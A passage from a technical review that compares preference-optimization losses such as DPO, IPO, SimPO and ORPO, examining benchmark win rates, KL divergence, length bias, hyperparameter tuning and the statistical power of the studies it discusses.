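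That term also directly affects the quantity on the horizontal axis. A hinge model can keep the preferred answers likely while moving far from the reference model on everything else, so hinge and DPO models at the same likelihood may have very different KL divergences from the reference model. The study is good evidence that all three methods can overshoot, but it cannot show which performs best at equal distance from the reference model.

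### What a comparison at equal KL leaves open

Two models with the same KL may have changed in different ways. Rafailov and colleagues tested how much of the change was due to length by fitting a straight line to the log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as a function of answer length, using answers from each trained model. Length explained much more of the change in the 1B models than in the larger ones, and more at small KL budgets than at large ones. A judge that favours longer answers could therefore rank one loss higher at low KL for a reason unrelated to quality.

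They also trained the 2.8B model with a length-corrected version of DPO. It did worse than ordinary DPO at low KL, although it had higher win rates once they adjusted for length, and it still over-optimized. No value of beta turns one method's curve into the other's. Which method is better depends on the KL range and on whether the win rate accounts for length.

Models with the same average KL can also differ in how that KL is spread across prompts. With an average of 10, one model may have a KL of 10 on every prompt, while another has 100 on a tenth of the prompts and zero on the rest. The second model behaves exactly like the reference on most prompts and may write nonsense on the others.

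The direction of the KL divergence matters too. Rafailov and colleagues redrew their plots using the divergence of the reference from the trained model, estimated from the drop in the log-probability of the preferred answers. The rise and fall looked much the same. The estimate works because they had fine-tuned the reference model on those answers, which therefore resemble its own output. With a general instruction-tuned model as reference, it could be far off. The training loss and the share of correctly ordered pairs again predicted win rate poorly. IPO seemed to be a partial exception, but the link disappeared among models of the same size.

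Comparing losses at equal KL also doesn't show how easily each one reaches the best region. By the fitted formula, a model gets at least 95 percent of the maximum when its KL is between about 0.5 and 1.8 times the best value. The fewer of a loss's betas that end in that window, the more carefully it needs tuning. Two losses with the same curve can differ greatly in this, which matters most to someone who can do only two or three runs.

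## Comparing tuned losses by benchmark win rate

Few published claims about preference losses come with a reward-KL curve. Authors usually train a model with each loss, run it on a chat benchmark and report a win rate. That result is a single point on the curve, and it doesn't show how far the model moved from the reference model or which side of the peak it ended up on. It can still support a fair comparison if the authors tuned each loss equally thoroughly.

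### What the benchmarks measure

AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench each test a model on a fixed list of questions, and a stronger model judges the answers. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) lists the details of each benchmark as follows.

| Benchmark | Questions | Opponent | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805, from five datasets | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and length-controlled |
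| Arena-Hard | 500 technical problems | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80, in eight categories | None | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | Average rating from 1 to 10 |

The opponents on the first two are much stronger than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in most studies of preference losses, so win rates of 10 to 30 percent are normal. Only the difference between two models' win rates against the same opponent matters.

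Model judges tend to favour longer answers, so AlpacaEval 2 has a length-controlled win rate. A regression predicts the judge's verdict partly from the difference in length, and the length-controlled figure is the win rate it predicts for answers of equal length. The version of Arena-Hard that Meng and colleagues used has no such correction.

Correcting for length can reverse a ranking. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct with DPO and with CPO, a method that adds a supervised term to a logistic loss. CPO had the higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (28.8 against 24.9 percent) and on Arena-Hard (22.6 against 16.3), but DPO had the higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (26.8 against 23.8). CPO's answers were on average 50 percent longer than SimPO's. Rankings by raw win rate may therefore partly reflect how much each loss lengthens answers.

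MT-Bench is too small to separate good models, but it does detect failures. Across nine preference methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct, ratings in the same study ranged only from 6.7 to 7.0, and Meng and colleagues warn that differences this small may be random. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, trained Mistral 7B with DPO at several betas and found that only beta = 0.01 did relatively well on MT-Bench. Some of the other models scored below the starting model, although their training curves and validation results on the training data looked similar.

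### Tuning before the benchmark

The main rule is to choose beta and the learning rate on different questions from those used for the final score. If an experimenter trains 24 models with one loss and reports the best AlpacaEval score among them, part of that score is luck, and a loss with more runs tends to benefit more (the section on chance works out how much this can matter). It is safer to hold back some prompts from the training data, score every run on them with a reward model or a cheaper judge, and run the benchmark only on the best model for each loss.

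As in a reward-KL sweep, the grid of betas and learning rates for each loss has to include the settings where its win rate peaks. A baseline tuned over three values of beta from an old paper is at a disadvantage against a new method tuned over twenty combinations. It also helps to report each winning model's average answer length and KL divergence, which show whether it won with longer answers or by moving further from the reference model.

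### An equal search for eight methods

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, ran a search of this kind for eight methods. Four of them (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are pairwise, meaning that the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. SimPO (Meng and colleagues) uses the logistic function but has no reference model. It replaces the margin with the difference in average log-probability per token, scaled by beta, minus a target γ (gamma). ORPO also applies the logistic function, but to the difference in log-odds, log(π / (1 − π)).

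The other four, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, are pointwise, meaning they raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score separately. Of the eight methods, only DPO and IPO are margin losses in the sense used so far, and the study doesn't include a hinge loss.

For the main chat comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each run started from a model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on 208,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. Preference training then made one pass, about 480 steps, through 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They also trained the 3B model on Reddit TL;DR summaries and the 7B and 14B Qwen 2.5 models on mathematics, in each case after supervised fine-tuning on data for that task.

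They tried at least six betas per method and planned four learning rates, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. Each run took three to six hours on eight GPUs, so a full grid of 24 runs for one method would take three to six days on one such machine. The search was not quite equal across methods. In the Llama runs, they skipped the lowest learning rate for DPO and IPO because results had worsened steadily as the rate fell. At 8B, they followed the advice of Meng and colleagues and gave SimPO a single learning rate and a fixed ratio of gamma to beta.

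ORPO and ASFT normally combine supervised and preference training in one stage and have no beta. To fit them into the study's design, Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the supervised part into its own stage and multiplied the log-odds by beta. In a separate test with Llama 3.1 8B, one-stage ORPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.8 percent, compared with 23.4 percent for DPO and 24.1 percent for ORPO with a separate supervised stage. Tuning beta raised ASFT's win rate on TL;DR by 43 points, to 87 percent. Both gains are far larger than any difference between DPO and IPO in the study, so comparing methods with different training pipelines can be very misleading.

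### The pairwise losses after tuning

The table gives each method's best results as percentages, with the published confidence intervals in brackets. The standard deviations of the 8B AlpacaEval scores are about 0.8 points.

| Method | Type | Best beta, 8B | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled), 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled), 3B | TL;DR, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | – | – | 10.3 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 35.6 |
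| DPO | pairwise | 0.003 | 26.8 | 19.0 (17.1–20.8) | 11.4 | 91.2 |
| IPO | pairwise | 0.001 | 28.2 | 19.1 (17.5–20.6) | 11.2 | 91.4 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 1.0 | 27.7 | 21.5 (19.6–23.4) | 10.6 | 91.6 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 0.5 | 28.3 | 20.9 (18.9–22.9) | 10.7 | 90.2 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 0.003 | 23.2 | 17.3 (15.5–19.1) | 10.4 | 92.6 |
| NCA | pointwise | 0.0003 | 23.2 | 15.1 (13.6–16.7) | 10.3 | 91.8 |
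| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 0.0003 | 23.2 | 15.2 (13.7–16.8) | 10.6 | 91.4 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 0.1 | 20.8 | 13.5 (11.9–15.0) | 10.6 | 87.2 |

The four pairwise methods have similar win rates. At 8B, they are within 1.5 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2. IPO leads DPO by 1.4 points there but by only 0.1 on Arena-Hard. At 3B, DPO leads IPO by 0.2 points.

DPO is also slightly ahead on the mathematics benchmarks, where a program can check the answers without a judge. Averaged over six test sets, DPO solved 30.2 percent of problems and IPO solved 30.0 percent with the 7B Qwen model. With the 14B model, DPO solved 32.8 percent and IPO 32.3 percent. The standard deviations are about 0.3 points. Neither loss wins consistently across models and tasks, which is good evidence that DPO and IPO perform about equally once tuned.

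The pairwise methods sometimes differ in win rate. With Mistral 7B, SimPO won 22.3 percent of its Arena-Hard comparisons and IPO won 15.9 percent, and their confidence intervals do not overlap. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, IPO led with 24.5 percent to SimPO's 23.1. SimPO differs from IPO in its length normalization and lack of a reference model as well as in the shape of its loss, so these results are not clear evidence about the effect of that shape.

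The TL;DR results add little, because seven of the eight methods won between 90 and 93 percent of comparisons, and with 500 test posts the standard error near 91 percent is about 1.3 points. The opposing summaries were too weak to show differences between the methods.

The best settings also test the curvature rule, which predicts that DPO's best beta should be about four times IPO's. The rule applies directly to Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments because they use the IPO paper's formula, with τ renamed beta, and sum log-probabilities over tokens.

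| Model and data | Best beta, DPO | Best beta, IPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, TL;DR | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.003 | 0.001 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.005 | 0.001 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, mathematics | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10 |

The ratios range from 2 to 10, with a geometric mean of 5.6, which agrees fairly well with a true ratio of 4 given how coarse the grids are. The best beta varied far more between tasks. DPO's ranged from 0.003 to 0.1, so with Llama 3.1 8B the common default of 0.1 would have been about 33 times too high for DPO and 100 times too high for IPO.

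The tie between DPO and IPO is useful to a practitioner, but at such small betas it is weak evidence about how the losses compare under strong regularization. At τ = 0.001, IPO's target margin is 500, and at beta = 0.003, DPO's gradient with respect to the margin is still half its starting size at a margin of 366. If most margins stayed well below these values in a run of 480 steps, both losses were nearly linear throughout, and the learning rate and number of steps mostly determined the results. The best models would then have come from a region where the two losses are nearly the same.

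Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted AlpacaEval win rate against KL divergence, keeping only the best learning rate at each beta. With Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise methods reached higher win rates than the pointwise ones, although the confidence intervals overlapped. With the 3B model, all eight methods looked similar. Because the plots leave out the weaker learning rates, they are better for comparing the methods' best win rates than for judging how easily each method reaches its best.

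Two features of the search could affect the rankings slightly. The winning settings appear to have been chosen by their AlpacaEval 2 scores, which makes those scores somewhat optimistic. Arena-Hard is a better check because its questions do not appear to have been used to choose the settings. DPO and IPO also both did best at 8B with the largest learning rate in the grid, 10⁻⁶, so they may score higher with a larger one.

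### Pairwise against pointwise

The difference that remained after tuning was between the pairwise and pointwise methods. At 8B, the pairwise methods averaged 27.7 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and the pointwise ones 22.6. Without ASFT, the weakest method, the gap is still 4.5 points. On Arena-Hard, the average gap was 4.9 points, although the intervals of DPO and the best pointwise method, APO-Zero, overlap. With Mistral 7B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on both benchmarks.

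To test the grouping, Gorbatovski and colleagues considered all 70 ways of dividing the eight methods into two groups of four. At 8B, no other division gave a larger gap on any of their four measures. At 3B, this held for only two measures, and the length-controlled gap was half a point.

Pairwise methods also did better than pointwise ones in mathematics. With the 14B Qwen model, the worst pairwise method solved 31.5 percent of problems and the best pointwise method solved 31.0 percent. The two groups scored nearly the same on the easiest test set, GSM8K, where pairwise methods averaged 86.7 percent and pointwise methods 86.4 percent. On MATH500, a harder set, they averaged 54.6 and 50.8 percent.

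Methods differ in both the type of loss and the score they use, so comparing them mixes the two effects. ORPO and ASFT provide a cleaner comparison because both use log-odds. At 8B, ORPO scored 28.3 and ASFT scored 20.8. Gorbatovski and colleagues also took two other scores from recent methods and built a pairwise and a pointwise loss from each. With one score, the 14B Qwen model solved 31.6 percent of problems using the pairwise loss and 29.2 percent using the pointwise loss. With the other, it solved 28.4 and 27.5 percent. Switching between log-ratio and log-odds scores made no consistent difference.

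Their explanation concerns prompt-specific bias, the average score that a model gives to the answers to a prompt. Suppose a model scores the preferred answer 3 and the rejected one 1. The logistic pairwise loss at beta = 1 is 0.13, and it stays at 0.13 if both scores rise by 10 or fall by 2. ASFT's loss, −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l), is 1.36 for the original scores, but it rises to 11.0 if both scores rise by 10 and drops to 0.63 if both fall by 2. A pointwise loss therefore keeps pushing the average towards a particular value even when the model already orders the answers correctly.

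Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that the extra job of removing the bias uses up some of the model's capacity. On easy tasks, the model has enough capacity for both jobs, and on very hard tasks it has too little to remove the bias at all, so the two types of loss perform alike in both cases. Pointwise losses do worse only on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

A small simulation supports the idea. A tiny neural network learned which of two answers was better from 2,000 examples, each with a random number as its prompt and two numbers as its answers. For about half of the prompts, the experimenters added the same constant to both answers. Without the constant, all the losses reached the same accuracy. With it, pointwise losses removed more of the bias and were less accurate in networks with three hidden units, while the methods were hard to tell apart with one unit and converged with more than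 four.

For language models, the evidence is indirect. Measured bias was higher after pairwise training with the 8B model, as the explanation predicts, but the results for the 3B model were mixed. The 3B chat task was also labeled "very hard" largely because the methods tied on it. Low win rates can't fully account for that tie, because the gap between the methods was also small in relative terms, about 5 percent of the pointwise average at 3B compared with 23 percent at 8B.

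Cal-DPO shows what a pointwise term adds. Write r_w and r_l for the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers to the reference model, so that ρ = r_w − r_l. Cal-DPO adds two squared terms to a DPO loss, and some algebra gives

(r_w − 1/(2β))² + (r_l + 1/(2β))² = ½ (ρ − 1/β)² + ½ (r_w + r_l)².

The first term on the right is an ordinary squared loss on the margin. The second penalizes moving both answers in the same direction, which DPO and IPO do not. But with the tuned beta of 0.0003, the target margin is about 3,300, so the push on the margin is probably much stronger than the penalty. Cal-DPO's win rate was still 5 points below IPO's. Either a weak penalty is enough to lower the win rate this much, or something else also held the method back.

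The learning rate might explain the gap. At 8B, Cal-DPO, NCA and APO-Zero all did best at the smallest learning rate in the grid, so each might have improved at a smaller one. A shortage of runs does not explain the gap, since the 8B grids contain 112 runs for the four pointwise methods and 67 for the four pairwise ones. The evidence for the gap is good for these models and for fixed preference pairs, but a search at lower learning rates would strengthen it.

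### Why the SimPO tables show larger gaps

Meng and colleagues had reported much larger differences between tuned losses two years earlier. They trained SimPO and eight existing methods in four settings. In the two "Base" settings, they took a pretrained model, ran supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, and then ran preference training on UltraFeedback. In the two "Instruct" settings, they started with a released chat model, which wrote five new answers to each prompt, and a ranking model picked the best and the worst as the pair. They state that they tuned every baseline thoroughly and report its best result.

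Each cell below gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the win rate on Arena-Hard.

| Starting point | DPO | IPO | SLiC-HF | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Base | 15.1 / 10.4 | 11.8 / 7.5 | 10.9 / 7.3 | 21.5 / 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 26.8 / 16.3 | 20.3 / 16.2 | 24.1 / 18.9 | 32.1 / 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, Base | 18.2 / 15.9 | 14.4 / 17.8 | 12.3 / 6.0 | 22.0 / 23.4 |
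| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 40.3 / 32.6 | 35.6 / 30.5 | 26.9 / 26.2 | 44.7 / 33.8 |

DPO beats IPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.3 to 6.5 points in every setting. On Arena-Hard, its lead is smaller and less consistent. The two losses nearly tie for Mistral Instruct, and IPO is ahead for Llama 3 Base. The AlpacaEval gaps are several times larger than those in the later study.

The Mistral Base row can be compared almost directly with the results of Gorbatovski and colleagues, who used the same model family, the same two datasets and the same benchmark. SimPO scored 21.5 percent in the first study and 23.1 in theirs, while IPO scored 11.8 and 24.5. The starting models scored similarly, at 8.4 and 6.9 percent, so IPO gained about 3 points in the first study and 18 in the second.

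IPO's score more than doubled between two studies that both tuned their methods, most likely because the regularization differed. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that IPO did best at τ = 0.001, which sets a target margin of 500. A search that stopped at 0.01, where the margin is 50, would have missed that setting. Averaging IPO's log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them could have had a similar effect. Whatever the cause, a gap of 3 to 6 points between losses in either study is weak evidence that one loss is better than another.

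SimPO's lead over DPO, from 3.8 to 6.4 points in these tables, isn't evidence about loss shape either, because both apply the logistic function, but to different inputs. When Meng and colleagues removed length normalization from SimPO, its score on Mistral Base fell from 21.5 to 11.9, and the model produced long, repetitive text. Setting gamma to zero reduced the score to 16.8, not far above DPO's 15.1. On Mistral Instruct, the same two changes reduced the score from 32.1 to 19.1 and 30.9, respectively. Much of SimPO's advantage on Mistral Base depends on gamma, a second parameter that DPO doesn't have. In the later study, SimPO led DPO by only 0.8 points with Llama 3.1 8B and trailed it with the 3B model and on mathematics.

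SLiC-HF did worst of the four in most cells, and on Llama 3 Instruct it scored only 0.9 points above the starting model on AlpacaEval 2. Meng and colleagues used the 2023 form of the loss, so the result does not apply to the hinge loss on β · ρ.

The best beta in their study also depended on the starting model. On Mistral Base, smaller betas improved the AlpacaEval score despite a higher KL divergence. They suggest that staying close to a weak reference model may not help. In some other settings, such as Llama 3 Instruct, a large beta of around 10 did better. A beta taken from a paper with a different starting model can therefore lower a baseline's score, even if it was the best value for that paper's model.

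### Which method tolerates a poor setting

Someone who can do only a few runs may care less about the best result than about a typical one. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024; earlier titled *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Human Alignment with *PO*) studied typical results for DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a new variant that divides each answer's log-ratio by its length. It did not test IPO or a hinge loss.

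Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, was trained on one safety dataset and tested on prompts from another, and a reward model scored its answers. DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO were tuned over the same learning rates and numbers of epochs. The search also covered five betas from 0.01 to 0.5 for DPO, six betas from 1 to 3.5 for LN-DPO, and 24 combinations of beta and gamma for SimPO.

DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO performed similarly at their best settings. SimPO's average score was 2.7 percent higher than DPO's, and LN-DPO's was 0.3 percent higher than DPO's. SimPO's answers were 23 percent shorter than DPO's, which averaged 120 tokens, and its KL divergence was 21 percent lower. DPO fell further behind at weaker settings. Its win rate against SimPO was 47.5 percent when each method used its best run, but 44.3 percent when each used its 75th-percentile run. SimPO and LN-DPO also had higher average scores than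 DPO across the whole grid.

Part of DPO's apparent fragility comes from the grid of betas tested. LN-DPO averages over about 120 tokens, which divides the effective beta by 120, so its betas of 1 to 3.5 correspond to DPO betas of roughly 0.008 to 0.03. Only one of DPO's five values, 0.01, lies in that range, and the largest is 17 times the top of the range. Ahrabian and colleagues note that many of the DPO runs failed to learn anything beyond the starting model. This is expected when beta is too large. DPO's grid also spanned a factor of 50, compared with 3.5 for LN-DPO, so DPO's results would probably have varied more even if the two losses were equally easy to tune.

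SimPO's small lead over DPO in their best runs is also less convincing because SimPO had almost five times as many runs to choose from. The study's advice to compare methods by what a limited search is likely to find is sound, but it requires search grids of equal width on a common scale.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also measure the drop from a method's best run to the average of its best three. At 8B, the drop was 0.7 points for DPO and SimPO, 1.1 for IPO and 2.6 for ORPO. By this measure, DPO is about as sensitive to hyperparameters as SimPO, although the best three runs are a narrower test than the whole grid.

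Beta moves the optimum when people disagree about a pair, although Liao and colleagues argue that it only rescales the gradient and that gamma is therefore the parameter that matters. For a given gamma and a given share of people who prefer one answer, the logistic loss is lowest at a fixed value of the scaled score gap. The unscaled gap is that value divided by beta, so halving beta doubles it.

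Methods also differ in how well they tolerate a weak starting model. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated preference training with Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning on between 1 and 100 percent of UltraChat. With 10 percent of the data, every method reached at least 95 percent of its full-data score. With 1 to 5 percent, DPO and IPO did better than the other methods, which may be because both keep the model close to its reference. For someone with little supervised data, this result is a better reason to prefer DPO or IPO to SimPO or ORPO than any difference in peak scores.

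## Telling a real difference from chance and from unequal tuning

Models trained with different losses rarely score exactly the same, even when each loss runs at its best settings. A two-point gap may come from the losses, but it may also come from the random seed that orders the training data, the choice of test questions, or a longer search for one loss's settings. A study that finds no difference may have trained too few models to detect one.

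### Twenty losses, five runs each

In the single-author preprint *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model with DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each. All runs used the same code and data. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Before training, the model solved 31 percent of the 1,319 test problems.

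The table shows five of the 20 losses. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, without correction for the number of comparisons.

| Loss | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Gap to DPO (points) | p-value | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 | +1.3 to +6.9 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 | −0.2 to +5.4 |
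| Hinge | 49.87 | 2.43 | +0.11 | 0.945 | −3.3 to +3.5 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 | −14.7 to −8.3 |

Li compared each loss with DPO using Welch's t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the variation across runs. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two losses were equally good. With 19 independent comparisons at the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 62 percent. Li therefore divided the threshold by 19 (the Bonferroni correction), which gives 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO at this threshold, and it was worse. Li concluded that changes to the loss function bring negligible gains and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO.

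### What five runs can detect

A stricter threshold prevents false alarms but also hides real differences. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to calculate the smallest gap that an experiment can reliably detect. For N runs per loss and equal spread, their method gives

gap ÷ standard deviation = (t₁ + t₂) · √(2/N).

Here t₁ is the value the test statistic must exceed, and t₂ is the extra margin needed for it to do so 80 percent of the time. With five runs per loss and a significance threshold of 0.0026, t₁ is 4.30 and t₂ is 0.89, so the detectable gap is 5.19 × 0.632 ≈ 3.3 standard deviations. The table converts this to points using the DPO runs' standard deviation of 2.27 points.

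| Runs per loss | Detectable gap at p < 0.05 | Detectable gap at p < 0.0026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 standard deviations (4.6 points) | 3.3 standard deviations (7.5 points) |
| 10 | 1.3 (3.0) | 1.9 (4.4) |
| 20 | 0.9 (2.1) | 1.3 (2.9) |
| 50 | 0.6 (1.3) | 0.8 (1.8) |

Li states that five seeds give 80 percent power to detect a gap of 0.8 standard deviations, or 1.0 point. This understates the detectable gap by a factor of four. At the corrected threshold, five runs per loss would detect a gap of 0.8 standard deviations about 2 percent of the time, and detecting it reliably would take about 50 runs per loss. One point is 0.44 of DPO's standard deviation, and detecting a gap that small would take about 155 runs per loss.

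The failure to find a better loss than DPO is therefore weak evidence that none exists. If IPO's true lead were the 2.6 points observed, a study of this size would find it significant at most about one time in ten. Four of the 19 comparisons have p-values below 0.05, two favoring DPO and two favoring the other loss, where chance alone would produce about one. This weakly suggests that some of the losses do differ at the settings used, although the comparisons are not independent because they all use the same five DPO runs. DPO and the hinge loss have nearly identical averages, but their true difference could still be as large as about 3.5 points.

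More runs would have been feasible at this size. All 100 runs took about 30 GPU-hours, so 20 runs of one loss would take about 6. At 7 billion parameters, where a run took nearly six hours, 20 runs would take about 116 GPU-hours.

### Chance in the training and chance in the questions

Repeating a run with different seeds helps only if the seed affects training. Li found that the program had never passed its seed to the component that shuffles the training data, which used seed 0 every time. DPO scored exactly 51.18 percent under three different seeds. Li fixed the fault and retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three working seeds each. DPO now averaged 49.08 percent, and SimPO fell from 43.44 to 38.67, so the single distinct run had overstated SimPO's score by almost 5 points.

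The repair also undermines one of the main figures, Li's estimate that the loss function has an effect of about 1 point. Before the repair, DPO, IPO and KTO (a method that learns from ratings of single answers) scored within 1.2 points of one another. Afterwards their scores spanned 3.2 points. Every IPO run scored between 52.0 and 52.5, and every DPO run between 48.2 and 49.6. A Welch test on those six scores gives a p-value of about 0.01, so IPO's lead at these settings is probably real.

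It is unclear why accuracy varied between runs in the 20-loss study. Li reports that for 12 of the 20 losses, the final training loss was byte-identical across all five seeds, which is a sign of the same fault. Yet accuracy varied between runs for all 20, with a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. Identical training should give identical models, and these models always chose the most probable next token, so their scores should have been identical too. DPO's standard deviation was 2.27 points in this study, compared with 0.61 in the three-seed check. Since the t-test divides by the spread, all the p-values depend on this unexplained variation.

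Chat benchmark results usually have intervals that reflect the choice of questions but not the variation between training runs, because each loss has only one trained model. Meng and colleagues report raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 12.5 percent for DPO and 9.4 for IPO on Mistral Base, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.9. The gap of 3.1 points is 2.3 times the combined standard deviation, but that ratio would fall to 1.6 if retraining with a new seed also moved each score by about 1 point. Their study doesn't measure the variation between seeds, and the GSM8K results suggest that it can be larger than that.

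### One setting for every loss

Li ran each loss only at what is described as its published default, without tuning it, because practitioners often work that way and 20 separate sweeps would be expensive. Li argues that tuning is unlikely to change the conclusion, since even the top-ranked loss failed the test despite a lead of more than 2 standard deviations. But the test required a lead of about 3.3, so the failure reflects the number of runs and isn't evidence about tuning.

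DPO and IPO both ran at beta = 0.1. The printed IPO formula uses beta for τ, so by the curvature rule IPO was regularized about four times as strongly as DPO. That could account for IPO's lead at 1.5 billion parameters. A DPO run at beta = 0.4 would be an easy way to test this.

Li's SimPO setting, beta = 0.1 and gamma = 0.5, is further from normal use. Meng and colleagues searched only betas of 2.0 and 2.5, the default in PyTorch's *SimPOLoss* is 2.0, and Ahrabian and colleagues recommend 1.0 to 1.5 after their own sweep. Li's beta is 10 to 25 times smaller than these values and is not a published default.

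SimPO scores answers by a per-token average, so it needs a much larger beta than DPO. The push on a pair is proportional to σ(γ − β · Δ), where Δ is the preferred answer's lead in log-probability per token. At gamma = 0.5 and beta = 2, this factor falls from 0.62 to 0.18 as the lead grows from 0 to 1. At beta = 0.1, it falls only from 0.62 to 0.60. The loss is then almost a straight line, and SimPO has no reference model to restrain training. *ξ-DPO* (2026) explains that a larger beta concentrates training on wrongly ordered pairs and suppresses pairs that the model already separates well, which makes results highly sensitive to beta. SimPO's 11.5-point deficit, the only significant result in the study, is therefore evidence about an unusual setting.

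### The reversed order at 7 billion parameters

With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ranking reversed. SimPO solved 85.8 percent of GSM8K problems, DPO 83.9, IPO 81.4, KTO 80.2 and supervised fine-tuning 76.4. Li reads this as an effect of model size. But the 7B runs also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, whereas the smaller models' runs trained all the weights. Li tested LoRA separately at 3 billion parameters and found little effect. However, the untrained 3B model scored only 10.7 percent under strict marking and 62.9 percent when the marking program accepted other answer formats, so that test mostly measured formatting.

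Formatting also matters at 7B. Under the flexible marking, DPO solved 85.0 percent, IPO 83.1, KTO 82.5 and SimPO 81.0, so SimPO fell behind all three losses it had beaten under the other marking. The 7B results also predate the seed repair and amount to one distinct run per loss. For scores near 84 percent on 1,319 problems, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 1 point. DPO's 2.5-point lead over IPO and SimPO's 2.0-point lead over DPO, both under the other marking, could easily be chance.

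The differences nearly disappeared on other tests. The models trained on GSM8K at 1.5B scored within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and within 0.47 points on the average of three general reasoning tests. Li takes this to mean that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. On the general tests, however, every trained model scored within 0.3 points of the untrained one. Because training barely changed these scores, they can't be used to compare the losses, and the near-ties are not evidence that DPO and IPO are equivalent.

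### The advantage of a longer search

Searching over settings also biases the best score upward. Suppose every setting of a loss is equally good and scores differ only by normally distributed noise. The best run will still score above the true average, and the expected excess grows with the number of runs.

| Runs tried | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess of the best run (standard deviations) | 0 | 0.85 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 1.95 | 2.23 |

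A loss with 24 runs therefore beats an identical loss with 6 by about 0.7 standard deviations on average. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, that is a lead of about 1 point from the extra runs alone. In practice the bias is somewhat smaller, because all runs are scored on the same benchmark questions and so share part of the noise.

Meng and colleagues searched four learning rates for every method, with three betas for DPO and twelve combinations of beta and gamma for SimPO. Full grids would give 12 runs for DPO and 48 for SimPO, and the extra runs would give SimPO an expected advantage of 0.6 standard deviations by chance. With a standard deviation of about 1 point on AlpacaEval 2, that is about 0.6 points, a small part of SimPO's lead of 3.8 to 6.4 points.

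The range of a search can matter more than its size. Meng and colleagues tried four values of τ for IPO, from 0.01 to 1.0, so IPO had more runs than DPO. But Gorbatovski and colleagues, in wider sweeps on the same Mistral model, found the best values at 0.001 for IPO and 0.005 for DPO. The smallest τ and the smallest beta that Meng and colleagues tried were both 0.01, which is ten times the best value for IPO but only twice the best value for DPO. If the code followed the printed formula, which sums log-probabilities, this probably explains much of IPO's poor showing against DPO in the Meng study.

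A fairer tuning budget need not be large. *Pre-DPO* (2025), which introduces a method for choosing a better reference model, used a two-stage search. It first tested seven betas for DPO, from 0.005 to 1.0, and twelve combinations for SimPO, all at a fixed learning rate. It then tried four learning rates on the two best settings of each. DPO got 15 runs and SimPO got 20, and the extra five runs give SimPO an expected advantage of only about 0.1 standard deviations. A two-stage search can still miss the best setting, because the best beta can change with the learning rate.

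### Equal grids in 3,500 runs

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms with equal budgets in more than 3,500 runs. The grid for each algorithm covered three learning rates, three weights on the KL penalty and up to three values of a parameter specific to that algorithm. The runs started from Gemma models with 2 billion parameters, and the study measured win rates against the starting model on 200 prompts, using a 2B and a 7B model as judges. Its version of DPO is online, meaning it collects new preferences during training, so the results apply only indirectly to the offline losses.

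| Loss | TL;DR summaries, 2B judge | TL;DR summaries, 7B judge | Helpful and harmless dialogue, 2B judge | Helpful and harmless dialogue, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62% | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| IPO | 66% | 69% | 48% | 51% |
| GPO | 61% | 64% | 46% | 49% |
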